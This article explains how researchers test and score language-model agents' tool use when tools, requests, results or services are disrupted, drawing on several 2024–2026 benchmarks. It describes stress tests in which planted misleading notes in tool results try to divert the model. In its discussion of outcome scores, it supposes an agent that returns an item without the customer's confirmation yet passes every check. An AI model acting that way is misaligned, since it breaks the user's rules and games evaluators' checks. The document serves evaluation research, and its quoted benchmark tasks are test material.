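# How to evaluate the reliability of language-model tool use under disruption

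## What a tool call consists of and how it can be disrupted

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up a timetable, query a database or send an email on its own, so developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary programs that run on request with inputs the model supplies. Search engines, calculators, calendars and company databases can all serve as tools. A model that works through tools, often over many steps, is called an agent.

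The connection between a model and its tools can break for ordinary reasons, such as when someone renames a tool, a user words a request vaguely, or a service goes down or returns a wrong number. Reliability under disruption is the extent to which the model still does what the user wanted in such conditions, or at least stops and reports the problem. Most of the evidence on how to measure it dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints that nobody has yet replicated. Researchers also disagree about what a test should score.

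### One call, from request to answer

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes a small task that contains all the parts of a tool call. A user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The client (the application that runs the model) sends the model this request and a list of available tools. These include `calculate_route`, which computes a route, and `estimate_travel_time`, which estimates how long a trip takes. Both take the same three arguments: an origin, a target and a profile (the mode of transport).

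Each tool in the list comes with a schema that describes its name, its arguments and their permitted values in machine-readable form. It also comes with a sentence or two in plain language about its purpose. The model has only this information about the tool and cannot see its code.

The model now has to choose a tool. Since the two neighbours accept identical arguments, the argument lists are no help in telling them apart. Only the names, the descriptions and the user's remark about the time point to `calculate_route`. Then the model fills in the arguments and writes out a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool:

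```json
{"name": "calculate_route",
 "arguments": {"origin": "hotel", "target": "expo", "profile": "metro"}}
```

This is the intended call, meaning the tool and arguments that the testers fixed in advance as correct (known in papers as the gold call). The model only writes the call. The client passes it to the program behind the tool, which executes it and returns a tool result. This record repeats the three arguments and adds a distance of 9 km and a duration of 22 minutes. The client appends the record to the model's text, and the model then writes the final answer for the user.

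*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the world is in a hidden state $s_t$, which includes what the user really wants, how each tool works inside and whether each service is healthy. The model receives only an observation $o_t$, made up of the request, the tool list and any earlier tool results. It then selects an action $a_t$, a pair of tool name and arguments, based on the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. Executing the tool changes the state and produces the next observation. (Many papers use "observation" for the tool result alone.) The formalism is useful mainly because it separates the state of the tools from the text about them. A model can reason correctly from that text and still choose the wrong action if the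 text is stale or false.

### The Model Context Protocol

Clients and tools need a common format for all this. Without one, connecting $n$ models to $m$ services can take $n \times m$ separate pieces of software. With a shared standard, it ideally takes only $n + m$, according to the Japanese trade article *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* (@IT). The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and donated to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port for AI applications (Model Context Protocol). When the maintainers announced the July 2026 revision, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

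In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. The client asks the server for its tool list, passes the list to the model, and forwards the model's call to the server. The specification's chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), permits the set of tools to change over time and lets a server notify clients when it does. The protocol therefore allows for tools that disappear or come back under a new name. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a schedule of two protocol releases a year, so the details here apply to the July 2026 revision.

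### Four entry points for a disruption

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes on purpose to see how the model responds. Zheng and colleagues distinguish four places where it can enter: the tool description, the request, the tool result and the running environment. The same task without any perturbation is the clean setting, which serves as the baseline. The metro trip can be disrupted at each of these places, and the particular disruptions below are illustrations.

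A tester can disrupt the tool description by renaming `calculate_route` to something like `svc_rt_07` while leaving the program behind it unchanged. A model that relied on the name now has to read the description, while `estimate_travel_time`, listed beside it, still has a clear name. Similar confusion occurs in deployed systems. MCP calls for unique tool names only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. Zhou and colleagues cite a case in which such a clash froze a widely used developer kit.

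The second part a tester can disrupt is the user's request. The tester rewrites the message so that it first mentions a taxi, then settles on the metro a sentence later. The intended call stays the same, but a model that relies on the first mention will fill in the wrong profile. Typos can also cause failures. In another case from Zhou and colleagues' collection, a misspelling in the user's text ended up in the tool name that the model wrote, and the program that dispatches calls crashed.

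A tester can disrupt the tool result after the model makes the intended call and the tool runs properly. For instance, the tester might add to the true record a second one for a 14 km bus route, with a note recommending it. The user asked for the metro, so the model should use the 9 km metro record and ignore the note. The tester can also rename the record's fields, delete a field, or insert an outdated value.

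The last source of disruption is the running environment. For example, the tool may time out after returning the distance but before returning the duration. The model then has to judge not only the content but also whether the call succeeded, failed or partly succeeded, and whether to try again. A timeout usually justifies a retry, but a refusal for lack of permission usually does not, because the second attempt will be refused too.

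A changed description or request reaches the model before it makes its call and can lead it to choose the wrong tool or arguments. A changed result or environment takes effect after the call, so the call itself may have been correct.

### Explicit and implicit, transient and permanent faults

A perturbation that makes a tool fail or return something wrong is a fault. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, sort faults along two lines. An explicit fault comes with an error message, whereas an implicit fault yields a result that has the right form and the wrong content. A transient fault goes away when the model repeats the call. A permanent fault does not, so the model has to find another tool or stop and report that it cannot finish. Applied to the metro trip, the two distinctions give four cases:

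| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The first call returns error 503, "Service Temporarily Unavailable"; the second returns 9 km and 22 minutes. | Every call returns error 410, "Tool Permanently Removed". |
| **Implicit** | The first call returns 9 km and 2 minutes; the second returns 9 km and 22 minutes. | Every call returns 9 km and 2 minutes. |

A metro that covers nine kilometres in two minutes would be travelling at 270 km/h, so an attentive reader of the record can spot the error. The implausible speed is the only sign of it, because every field is present and every value has the right type. MCP lets a tool declare a schema for its output, and clients should check each result against that schema. The check will catch a missing duration or a word where a number belongs, but it will accept 2 as well as 22 if the schema requires only a number. If the tool had returned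 32 minutes, the record alone would have given no reason to suspect an error.

Error codes also hint at whether a fault will last. Code 429 ("Too Many Requests") suggests waiting and trying again, while code 403 ("Access Forbidden") suggests that retrying won't help. An implicit fault gives no such hint, so the model must first detect that something is wrong and can then find out whether the problem lasts only by calling the tool again.

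A fault that a tester counts as explicit may never be shown to the model, because MCP reports errors in two ways. A tool execution error, such as a failed service or a date out of range, is returned in the tool result and flagged as an error. Clients should show it to the model so that the model can correct itself. A protocol error means that the request itself is wrong, for example because it names an unknown tool. The specification permits clients to show these errors to the model, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide to the protocol's TypeScript kit, says that the model never sees them. So if a model misspells `calculate_route`, the error may appear only in the client's log. A tester who counts a fault as explicit should check that the message reached the model.

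### From one call to a chain

Suppose the user also wants the metro trip in a calendar. The model then has to call `calculate_route` and use the duration it returns to set the end time in a second call, which creates the calendar entry. If an implicit fault changes the duration from 22 minutes to 2, the calendar tool will store the wrong end time without returning an error. In a chain like this, where one call's output becomes the next call's input, an error can surface several steps after it arose, or never produce an error message.

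Zhu and colleagues represent such tasks as directed acyclic graphs. Each node is a tool call, each arrow carries data from one call to a later one, and no path leads back to its start. Solutions take 5 to 15 steps. Some graphs contain substitutes, which are different tools or sequences of tools that do the same job, so a model can work around a permanent fault. Others form a single line with no substitutes, so a model that meets a permanent fault can only stop and report it.

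A call in a chain can also change the conditions under which later calls run. Once one call has booked a meeting, a later query about free slots should no longer return that slot. A call that would have worked at step two may therefore fail at step five. Retrying a call that changes something, such as one that sends an email, might also do harm, whereas repeating a request for a route does not.

Since the July 2026 revision, MCP has also had no session connecting one call to the next. A server that needs to link calls returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into every later call. The specification's example is a shopping basket with the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. If the model drops a character, the next call will fail even if the model chose the right tool and got all the other arguments right.

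### Why testers simulate the tools

Live services are poorly suited to testing because routes change, providers limit the number of requests, and an outage can make the model being tested at the time look worse than the others. Testers therefore often write their own tools with fixed outputs. In Zheng and colleagues' environment, `calculate_route` with the arguments hotel, expo and metro always returns 9 km and 22 minutes. Before introducing any disruption, they execute each intended call and keep only the tasks for which it produces the expected result. Zhu and colleagues built 270 simulated tools on static lookup tables and also fixed the false responses in advance, so every model that encounters a given fault receives the same false response.

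When the tools' behavior is held constant, a tester can attribute a difference between the clean and disturbed runs to the perturbation or the model. Some randomness remains because models commonly sample their words and can answer the same input differently. The larger drawback is that the test is less realistic. Zheng and colleagues concede that production services add logins, request limits, lasting side effects and vendor-specific error conventions, and a lookup table reproduces these only to the extent that someone has written them in.

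### Two failures with the same answer

After a run ends, the tester scores it. An outcome score is 1 if the final answer or the final state of the system matches the expected one, and 0 if it does not. A process-level measure is a score or label that the tester computes from the steps the model took.

In one run of the metro task, the tester renames `calculate_route` to `svc_rt_07`. The model calls `estimate_travel_time` instead, with all three arguments correct, receives a duration of 22 minutes, and tells the user that the trip takes 22 minutes by metro. In another run, the tester keeps the original names but moves the distance into a nested field with an unfamiliar label. The model makes the intended call but overlooks the distance and gives the user the same answer.

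The two answers are identical, both omitting the 9 km, and both get an outcome score of 0. A process-level measure shows that the model failed at choosing the tool in the first run and at reading the result in the second. A clearer tool name would probably fix the first failure but would not help with the second.

A process-level measure requires a record of the model's steps and a standard for judging them, in addition to the expected answer needed for an outcome score. That standard can be too strict. For example, a model might call `estimate_travel_time`, notice that the distance is missing, call `calculate_route` and give the user the right answer. Its outcome score would be 1, but comparing each step with the intended call would still mark the first step as an error.

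## The case for scoring the final result

A user who asks for a metro route gets the same answer whether or not the model tried the wrong tool first. Supporters of outcome scores therefore argue that a test should check the answer the user receives. They think a score that penalizes the wrong first choice mostly measures whether the model worked the way the tester expected.

Advocates of scoring the final result mean more than the model's closing message. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) makes the distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

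Scoring the final result can be stricter than checking individual calls. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Many of the failed runs ended normally, after valid calls that changed the database. A model can call the right tool for the wrong customer, or make one change too many, and each call will still look valid. A tester who only checked whether calls were valid would have counted many of the failed runs as successes.

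### Many valid paths

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. In the company's experience, such tests break easily because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Anthropic writes in its guide that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* contains similar advice for complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

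Disruption strengthens this argument. In the clean setting, a short task may have only one sensible path. But once `calculate_route` has timed out, the model can retry immediately, wait and retry, or look for another tool that supplies the missing duration, and any of these may lead to the right answer. A tester who fixes one reference sequence in advance has to guess which recovery the model will choose, and may penalize a sound recovery that differs from it.

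Anthropic's own example of an unforeseen solution also suggests a weakness in scoring the final result, though. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution did. Benchmarks in this family compare the final database with an expected one, so a check of the result, not the path, probably rejected the better solution. Designers can overlook a good alternative whether they specify one correct result or one correct path.

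The guide is also less absolute than the sentence about paths suggests. Its sample checks for a refund agent include whether the agent called the tool that verifies the customer's identity, presumably because a refund to an unverified caller is wrong even when the money arrives. For tasks with several parts, the guide recommends partial credit. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund does better than one that fails immediately, and scoring both 0 would hide that difference.

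### Checks that need no judge

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores end states for a practical reason. Conversations about the same task can vary widely, and grading them often requires users to judge whether the agent solved the problem and experts to judge whether it followed the rules. Comparing the final database with the expected one is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

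Their benchmark simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer. The model being tested plays the agent and works through tools that read or change a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of the two is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The score is

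$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, which here means that the return of the bottle is the only change. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up orders and products in any sequence and word its messages as it likes.

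Scoring the final result makes grading easier but preparation harder, because each task must have exactly one correct end state. If the customer's instructions leave the payment method open, two correct runs can produce different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions after trial runs until they were certain no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with one model and inspected every task it rarely or never completed successfully.

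Li and colleagues use more elaborate checks. Each task has conditions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ on the final state and on side effects, meaning any changes the agent made along the way. The verdict is the product of all the conditions, so a run passes only if it meets every one. The agent can take any path to the required state, but a single unauthorized change to an unrelated record fails the run. In 30 of the tasks, yes-or-no criteria also cover the wording of the final message, such as whether it contained a required disclosure. A database comparison can't settle those criteria, so the scoring is not entirely free of judgement.

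Scoring the final result is also less reliable when the expected result contains errors. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the errors were corrected and the model was run with a less restrictive client.

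### Repeated runs and pass^k

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to outcome scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that a single success rate does not show whether agents behave consistently across runs, withstand perturbations, fail predictably and limit the severity of their errors. They propose twelve metrics instead. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

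Supporters of outcome scores can accept much of this and still score the final result. A tester can measure consistency by repeating a task and robustness by disturbing the run, checking the result each time.

For repetition, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

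$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only successes.

Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 8 runs and the tester wants to know the chance of two successes in two tries. Eight runs form 28 pairs. The failed run is in 7 of them, so the other 21 contain only successes, and the estimate is 21/28, or 0.75. Squaring the success rate of 7/8 would give about 0.77, which is slightly too high because squaring also pairs each run with itself.

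If a model's true success rate is 90% and its runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. Someone who relies on it eight times is therefore more likely than not to see at least one failure.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. For the model with 7 successes in 8 runs, pass@2 is 1, because every pair of runs includes at least one success. This measure is useful to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but a customer whose booking has gone wrong can't choose among attempts.

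The 0.43 figure holds only if every task has a 90% chance of success. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the average is also 90%, but pass^8 is 0.90. So pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. In the 2024 experiments, the best model, gpt-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was just under 25%, so the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

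Current models differ in this respect more than their single-run scores would suggest. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times:

| Model | One run | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 trails Claude Opus 5 by 9 points on one run and by 30 points on twenty runs. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but can solve few of them dependably.

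Tests differ in what changes from run to run. In τ-bench, the task and tools stay the same, but the model playing the customer words its messages differently each time. Yao and colleagues set the agent's sampling temperature to zero and used the usual temperature for the simulated customer, so their repeated runs already include a mild perturbation of the request.

Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark, released its successor, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds customer-service tasks at a fictional bank, where the agent has to search 698 documents for the rules that apply. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, scored 25.5% on a single run and 9.3% on pass^4. According to the accompanying paper, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the same model reached 13.4% on pass^4 with a different search tool, so the setup with the best single-run score was not the most consistent.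 GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% on a single run and 20.6% on pass^4 under a standardized search setup. On the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a single run.

### Adding stress with ReliabilityBench

To learn how a model copes when a tool breaks, the tester has to change the conditions while keeping the same check, because repetition alone doesn't show this. The voice tasks in τ³-Bench do this by varying the audio. Sierra reports that agents from three providers solved 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio, and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions.

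Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repetition with two kinds of stress in a single function, the reliability surface:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\text{pass}^k(\text{perturb}_\varepsilon(\tau)) \mid \lambda\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, and $R$ is the average chance that all $k$ runs succeed at rewording level $\varepsilon$ and fault level $\lambda$. $R(1, 0, 0)$ is the ordinary success rate with no rewording or faults.

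The $k$ axis is the number of runs that must all succeed. The $\varepsilon$ axis is how much the tester changes the wording of the request. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the request may also contain irrelevant details, a full paraphrase or a correction halfway through. None of this changes the expected end state, so one check serves every version. In a travel task, for example, the user asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the database holds one flight at 500 and one at 300. The check is whether Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper flight.

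The $\lambda$ axis sets how often faults occur in tool calls. At 0.2, the level Gupta tested, the configured failure rate is 17.5%. Half of these faults are timeouts and rate-limit errors. The other half are incomplete results, changed formats and outdated values, so the mix includes both explicit and implicit faults.

Gupta ran 20 tasks with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs. With three levels of rewording, two levels of faults and two runs each, this came to 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested individual types of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and in 141 of 160 (88.1%) at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

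The results for faults are less certain. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete results, 93.75% with refusals for too many requests, and 96.25% with a mixture of faults. Gupta concludes that refusals do the most damage, but each condition had only 80 runs, and agents failed just two more runs with refusals than with the mixture. Gupta also reports that faults lowered reliability by 7.5 points for one agent design and 10 for the other. The results show exactly these drops for rewording, and they fit poorly with a 96.25% success rate under mixed faults.

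The experiment used $k = 2$, twenty tasks and two models several generations old, so it covers only a small part of the surface. Its design is more useful than its numbers, because a tester can fill in the same grid with more runs and newer models to see whether a model that withstands rewording and faults separately also withstands them together.

### Recoverable faults in ToolBench-X

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolBench-X, a much larger test. It has 1,106 tasks, most of them with four tools, and each task has one correct final answer, such as an amount, a date or a count. Tian and colleagues took working tools and added one of five types of perturbation, which they call hazards. The last column below shows their results averaged over twelve models.

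| Hazard | What goes wrong | How to recover | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description, for instance in field names or units | Map the actual behavior back to the description | 0.42 |
| Invocation error | The model's arguments arrive truncated, renamed or not at all | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 0.26 |
| Execution failure | A valid call ends in a timeout or a crash | Retry a limited number of times, or use another tool | 0.33 |
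| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected format | Extract the value and convert it | 0.58 |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory results | Check each source and resolve the contradiction | 0.32 |

A low score would mean little if the hazards had made the tasks impossible. Tian and colleagues therefore kept at least one path to the correct answer in every task. They ran both the clean path and the recovery path automatically, and human reviewers also checked the tasks. The model may take any path it finds, because the score depends on the result.

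The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, had an overall accuracy of 0.513, compared with 0.453 for GPT-5.4 and 0.410 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models did much better with odd formats than with garbled arguments. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since the testers assigned each hazard only to tasks that suited it.

These scores come from disrupted tasks, so on their own they don't show how much of the failure is due to the disruption. To measure this, Tian and colleagues ran five models on a sample of 200 tasks with and without the hazards. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 points higher with the clean tools, so most of these models could have done a large share of the tasks they failed under disruption.

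Tian and colleagues ran two further experiments on the same 200 tasks to find the reason. In one, they gave a model that had failed a task a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools, but not the answer. This raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points and recovered roughly 60 to 80% of the loss. In the other, they gave the model ten more rounds of interaction and no explanation, which added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for instance, reached an accuracy of 0.840 with the explanation and 0.520 with the extra rounds. They infer that models mainly fail to diagnose the problem, and that most could recover if they knew what it was.

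The comparison is a good one because both groups got a second chance but only one got a diagnosis. However, the instructions allowed the models at most one retry per failed tool unless a recovery hint was present. A hint may therefore have lifted this limit as well as supplied a diagnosis, and the limit may have made the extra rounds less useful. Diagnosis probably matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate its effect from that of permission to keep trying.

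### Unlocated failures and lucky successes

Even with hints and a clean comparison, the accuracy figures don't show where a run went wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 scored almost the same on ToolBench-X, at 0.425 and 0.420. Tian and colleagues sorted the failed runs by whether the model kept calling tools after the first error, and how often. In 54% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures, the model had kept calling tools without recovering, and in 18% it had given up early. For GLM-5.1, the shares were 39% and 48%. A developer would therefore want to teach DeepSeek-V4-Pro to change its approach and GLM-5.1 to persist.

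These categories still don't identify the step that failed. To get closer, Yao and colleagues had to read 40 failed gpt-4o runs from τ-bench by hand. Four failed because of errors in the simulated customer's instructions. Of the other 36, 55% involved wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer, 25% a wrong decision about the rules, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed. All had scored 0. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop's rules allowed only one exchange call per order. The agent exchanged only the first item in that call, so it could no longer exchange the second. The final database shows that an exchange is missing, but not that the first call, which succeeded, caused the failure.

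A score of 1 can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues concede that it may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. For example, an agent might break the shop's rules by returning the right water bottle without waiting for the customer to confirm, but still leave the database exactly as expected. A run can also reach the right result after an invalid call.

Repeated runs expose some of these successes, because a model that guessed a missing value correctly once is unlikely to do so eight times. But they don't expose a shortcut that always works in the test. An agent that always returns the right bottle without asking for confirmation has a pass^8 of 1, even though it would also return the bottle of a customer who was about to change her mind.

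## The case for locating the first failed stage of a call

Suppose a model requests a taxi route when the user wanted the metro. The wrong argument is the symptom, the error visible at the end of the call. The source is the point where the model first departed from the intended procedure, which may be earlier. The model may have misread the request, or it may have confused two tools and filled in arguments that suited the wrong one. A developer who sees only the symptom might add instructions about reading requests, which wouldn't help a model that confuses tools.

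Yao and colleagues had to read failed runs by hand to find out what had gone wrong. Supporters of locating the first failed stage want the test to supply that information for every run. They can accept that the final result determines whether the user got what they wanted, but they object that it gives a developer too little information about the source of the failure, which a repair has to address.

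*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of a tool call that can fail because the agent wrote a wrong argument, because an outside service was down, or because the tool returned malformed data and the agent didn't check it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and labeling them all "tool failure" would hide which one applies. Similarly, Soni explains in *ToolFailBench* that a model that never calls a tool it needs can have much the same accuracy score as one that calls the tool and ignores the result. Training a model to call tools more often might fix the skipped calls but would not fix the ignored results.

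### Scoring the steps separately

Early tests of this kind gave each step its own score. In *T-Eval*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) divided tool use into six abilities: planning a sequence of calls, reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool, working out its arguments, writing the call in the required format, and judging the result. They generated 1,500 queries with solutions, kept the 553 that passed two rounds of human checks, and split these into 23,305 small test cases.

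To test tool choice, for example, they give the model the correct first steps of a solution and ask only for the next tool, so mistakes it would have made in those steps can't lower its score on this test. To test how well the model judges results, they show it one tool result and ask it to pick one of five verdicts, such as "success", "input error" or "irrelevant response".

Scoring each stage separately revealed weaknesses that an average would have hidden. Claude 2 scored 87.1 on planning in plain text but only 70.4 on judging results. Qwen-72B, an open model, scored 84.5 on working out a tool call's arguments in plain text but 66.1 in JSON, the structured format that most products use. GPT-4 did slightly better in JSON than in plain text. Chen and colleagues conclude that open models needed training on strict formats. However, they also marked the JSON answers more strictly, which probably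 explains part of Qwen's drop.

All of these models are now obsolete, but the design's main limitation applies to newer models too. The model always starts from a correct opening, so it never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. The scores therefore show which abilities are weak, but not where a run would have gone wrong if the model had worked alone.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, let the model write the whole call and then scored three steps in order:

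$$s_{\text{tool}} = \mathbb{1}[t = \hat{t}\,], \qquad s_{\text{param}} = s_{\text{tool}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[P = \hat{P}\,], \qquad s_{\text{value}} = s_{\text{param}} \cdot \prod_{i} \mathbb{1}[c_i = \hat{c}_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model calls tool $t$ with the set of argument names $P$ and the values $c_i$, and a hat marks the intended tool, names and values. Each score includes the previous one as a factor, so a call to the wrong tool gets 0 at every step. The drop in average score from one step to the next is therefore the share of calls that first failed at the later step.

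Ye and colleagues used 105 user queries and altered the names of tools and arguments. They misspelled some, reversed others or replaced them with random strings, and in the harshest setting swapped the tools' names or added a new compulsory argument. A final setting combined one change to the tools with one change to the arguments. Converted from percentages into numbers of queries, GPT-4's results were:

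| Where the call first failed | Clean setting | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 21 | 44 |
| Set of arguments | 29 | 20 |
| Values | 13 | 9 |
| Nowhere (fully correct) | 42 | 32 |

GPT-4's final score fell from 42 to 32 correct calls, and almost all of the added failures occurred when it chose a tool. After choosing the right tool, it identified the right arguments in 55 of 84 cases in the clean setting and 41 of 61 with the changes, about two thirds each time. The 61 cases may have been easier, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Human participants chose the right tool 88.6% of the time in the clean setting and 85.7% with the combined changes, so the altered tools were still recognizable.

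One of their findings also shows how much a stage label can leave unexplained. GPT-4 chose the right tool less often when tool names had small misspellings (77.1%) than when they were reversed or random (84.3%). It tended to correct the spelling. For example, a GPT-family model offered a tool called `predOict_aTge` would write `predict_age`, which did not exist. Such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's tool-selection errors in the misspelled setting. The scores correctly place these failures at the choice of tool, but the model had apparently identified the right tool and only miscopied its name.

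RoTBench covers a single round and changes only names and arguments. It therefore can't show what a model does with a strange tool result.

### What a ToolRobustBench test contains

ToolRobustBench, the source of the metro task, extends the idea to the whole call, including what happens after the tool has run. Zheng and colleagues describe each test instance as

$$I = (x, \mathcal{R}, t^*, a^*, o^*, y^*, p).$$

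Here $x$ is the user's request and $\mathcal{R}$ is the list of available tools. The starred entries are the intended tool, the intended arguments, the tool's true output and the expected final result. The last entry, $p$, is the perturbation the tester applied and its strength.

If the perturbation affects the tool description or the request, the model writes a call and the scorer executes it. If it affects the tool result or the running environment, the model completes its call, then receives the altered result or an account of what happened during execution, and must decide what to conclude. The test covers only one call, so the model has no later turn in which to recover.

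Zheng and colleagues divide the process into five stages:

| Stage | What the model has to do | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| S1: tool selection | Choose the right tool | No call, wrong tool |
| S2: schema grounding | Understand names, descriptions and schemas | Wrong tool, invalid format |
| S3: argument binding | Turn the request into arguments | Missing or incorrect argument |
| S4: handling of results and feedback | Interpret what comes back | Incorrect argument, invalid format, runtime failure |
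| S5: task success | Complete the task | Any of the above |

S5 records only whether the task succeeded, so the scorer traces every failure to one of the stages S1 to S4. The same symptom can belong to several stages. The model may choose the wrong tool because it selected carelessly or because it misunderstood a description, and "incorrect argument" appears under both S3 and S4. The call is already over by S4, so the label there apparently means the model took a wrong value from the tool result.

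### Fourteen kinds of perturbation and three levels of severity

Within the four entry points for a disruption, the benchmark has 14 subtypes:

| Entry point | Subtype | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Name shift | Replaces a tool's name with an alias or an internal-looking code |
| | Description abstraction | Removes phrases that directly match the request |
| | Sibling confusability | Makes neighboring tools look more alike |
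| Request | Indirectness | Paraphrases the request or scatters the clues across sentences |
| | Underspecification | Makes quantities vague or leaves values implicit |
| | Distraction | Adds irrelevant context or a secondary goal |
| | Conflict | Adds a contradictory condition or a late revision |
| Tool result | Structure noise | Renames, reorders or nests the fields |
| | Evidence loss | Drops fields or cuts off supporting evidence |
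| | Corruption | Inserts outdated values, wrong units or a false fact |
| | Evidence competition | Adds rival candidates or misleading notes |
| Running environment | Availability failure | Makes the service unavailable or lets it time out partway |
| | Variability | Mixes old and new fragments, or attempts that contradict each other |
| | Feedback quality | Gives vague advice on retrying or an unreliable failure label |

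Each subtype comes in a light, a medium and a heavy version. Every operation has a fixed strength score that reflects how much information it removes or obscures. Replacing `get_weather` with a readable alias gets a low score, and replacing it with an internal code gets a higher one. For changes to requests, results and the environment, a version's severity is the sum of its operations' scores. For changes to the tool description, Zheng and colleagues also measure how far the name has changed, how many words of the description remain, and how similar the neighboring tools have become.

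A light version uses one weak operation, a medium version uses a stronger operation or adds a second, and a heavy version uses the strongest available, often combined with others. Before any model receives the tasks, a program checks that the scores rise from light to medium to heavy, that the light version changes something, and that each version belongs to only one subtype.

This procedure sets severity from the tasks alone. If a tester instead defined "heavy" as whatever models found hardest, success would be guaranteed to fall as severity rose. However, the scores don't put different subtypes on a common scale of difficulty. A heavy change to a tool's name and a heavy change to a tool result are each the strongest of their kind, but they may not be equally disruptive.

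### How the scorer traces a failure to its source

When a run fails, the scorer first determines the observed error, that is, the symptom. It works through a fixed list of checks and takes the label from the first one that fails:

1. Did the model write a call?
2. Does the call have a valid format?
3. Does the tool's name correspond to a tool in the list?
4. Is it the intended tool?
5. Are all required arguments present?
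6. Do their values match the intended ones?
7. Did the execution succeed or, when the perturbation came after the call, did the model reach the right decision?

The scorer then compares the observed error with two sets of errors that the testers drew up in advance for each entry point. Expected primary errors are failures that this kind of perturbation should cause directly, and allowed spillovers are later symptoms that could plausibly follow from them. For example, when a tool description is changed, choosing the wrong tool is an expected primary error, and passing an incorrect argument is an allowed spillover.

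If the observed error is in the expected set, the scorer also records it as the primary error. If it is an allowed spillover, the scorer traces it back to the earliest compatible stage and records the failure there as the primary error. This is a cascade, because the observed and primary errors differ. If the error fits neither set, the scorer reports a boundary violation, meaning the perturbation may have affected a stage it wasn't supposed to. The scorer doesn't use a language model, so the same run always gets the same labels.

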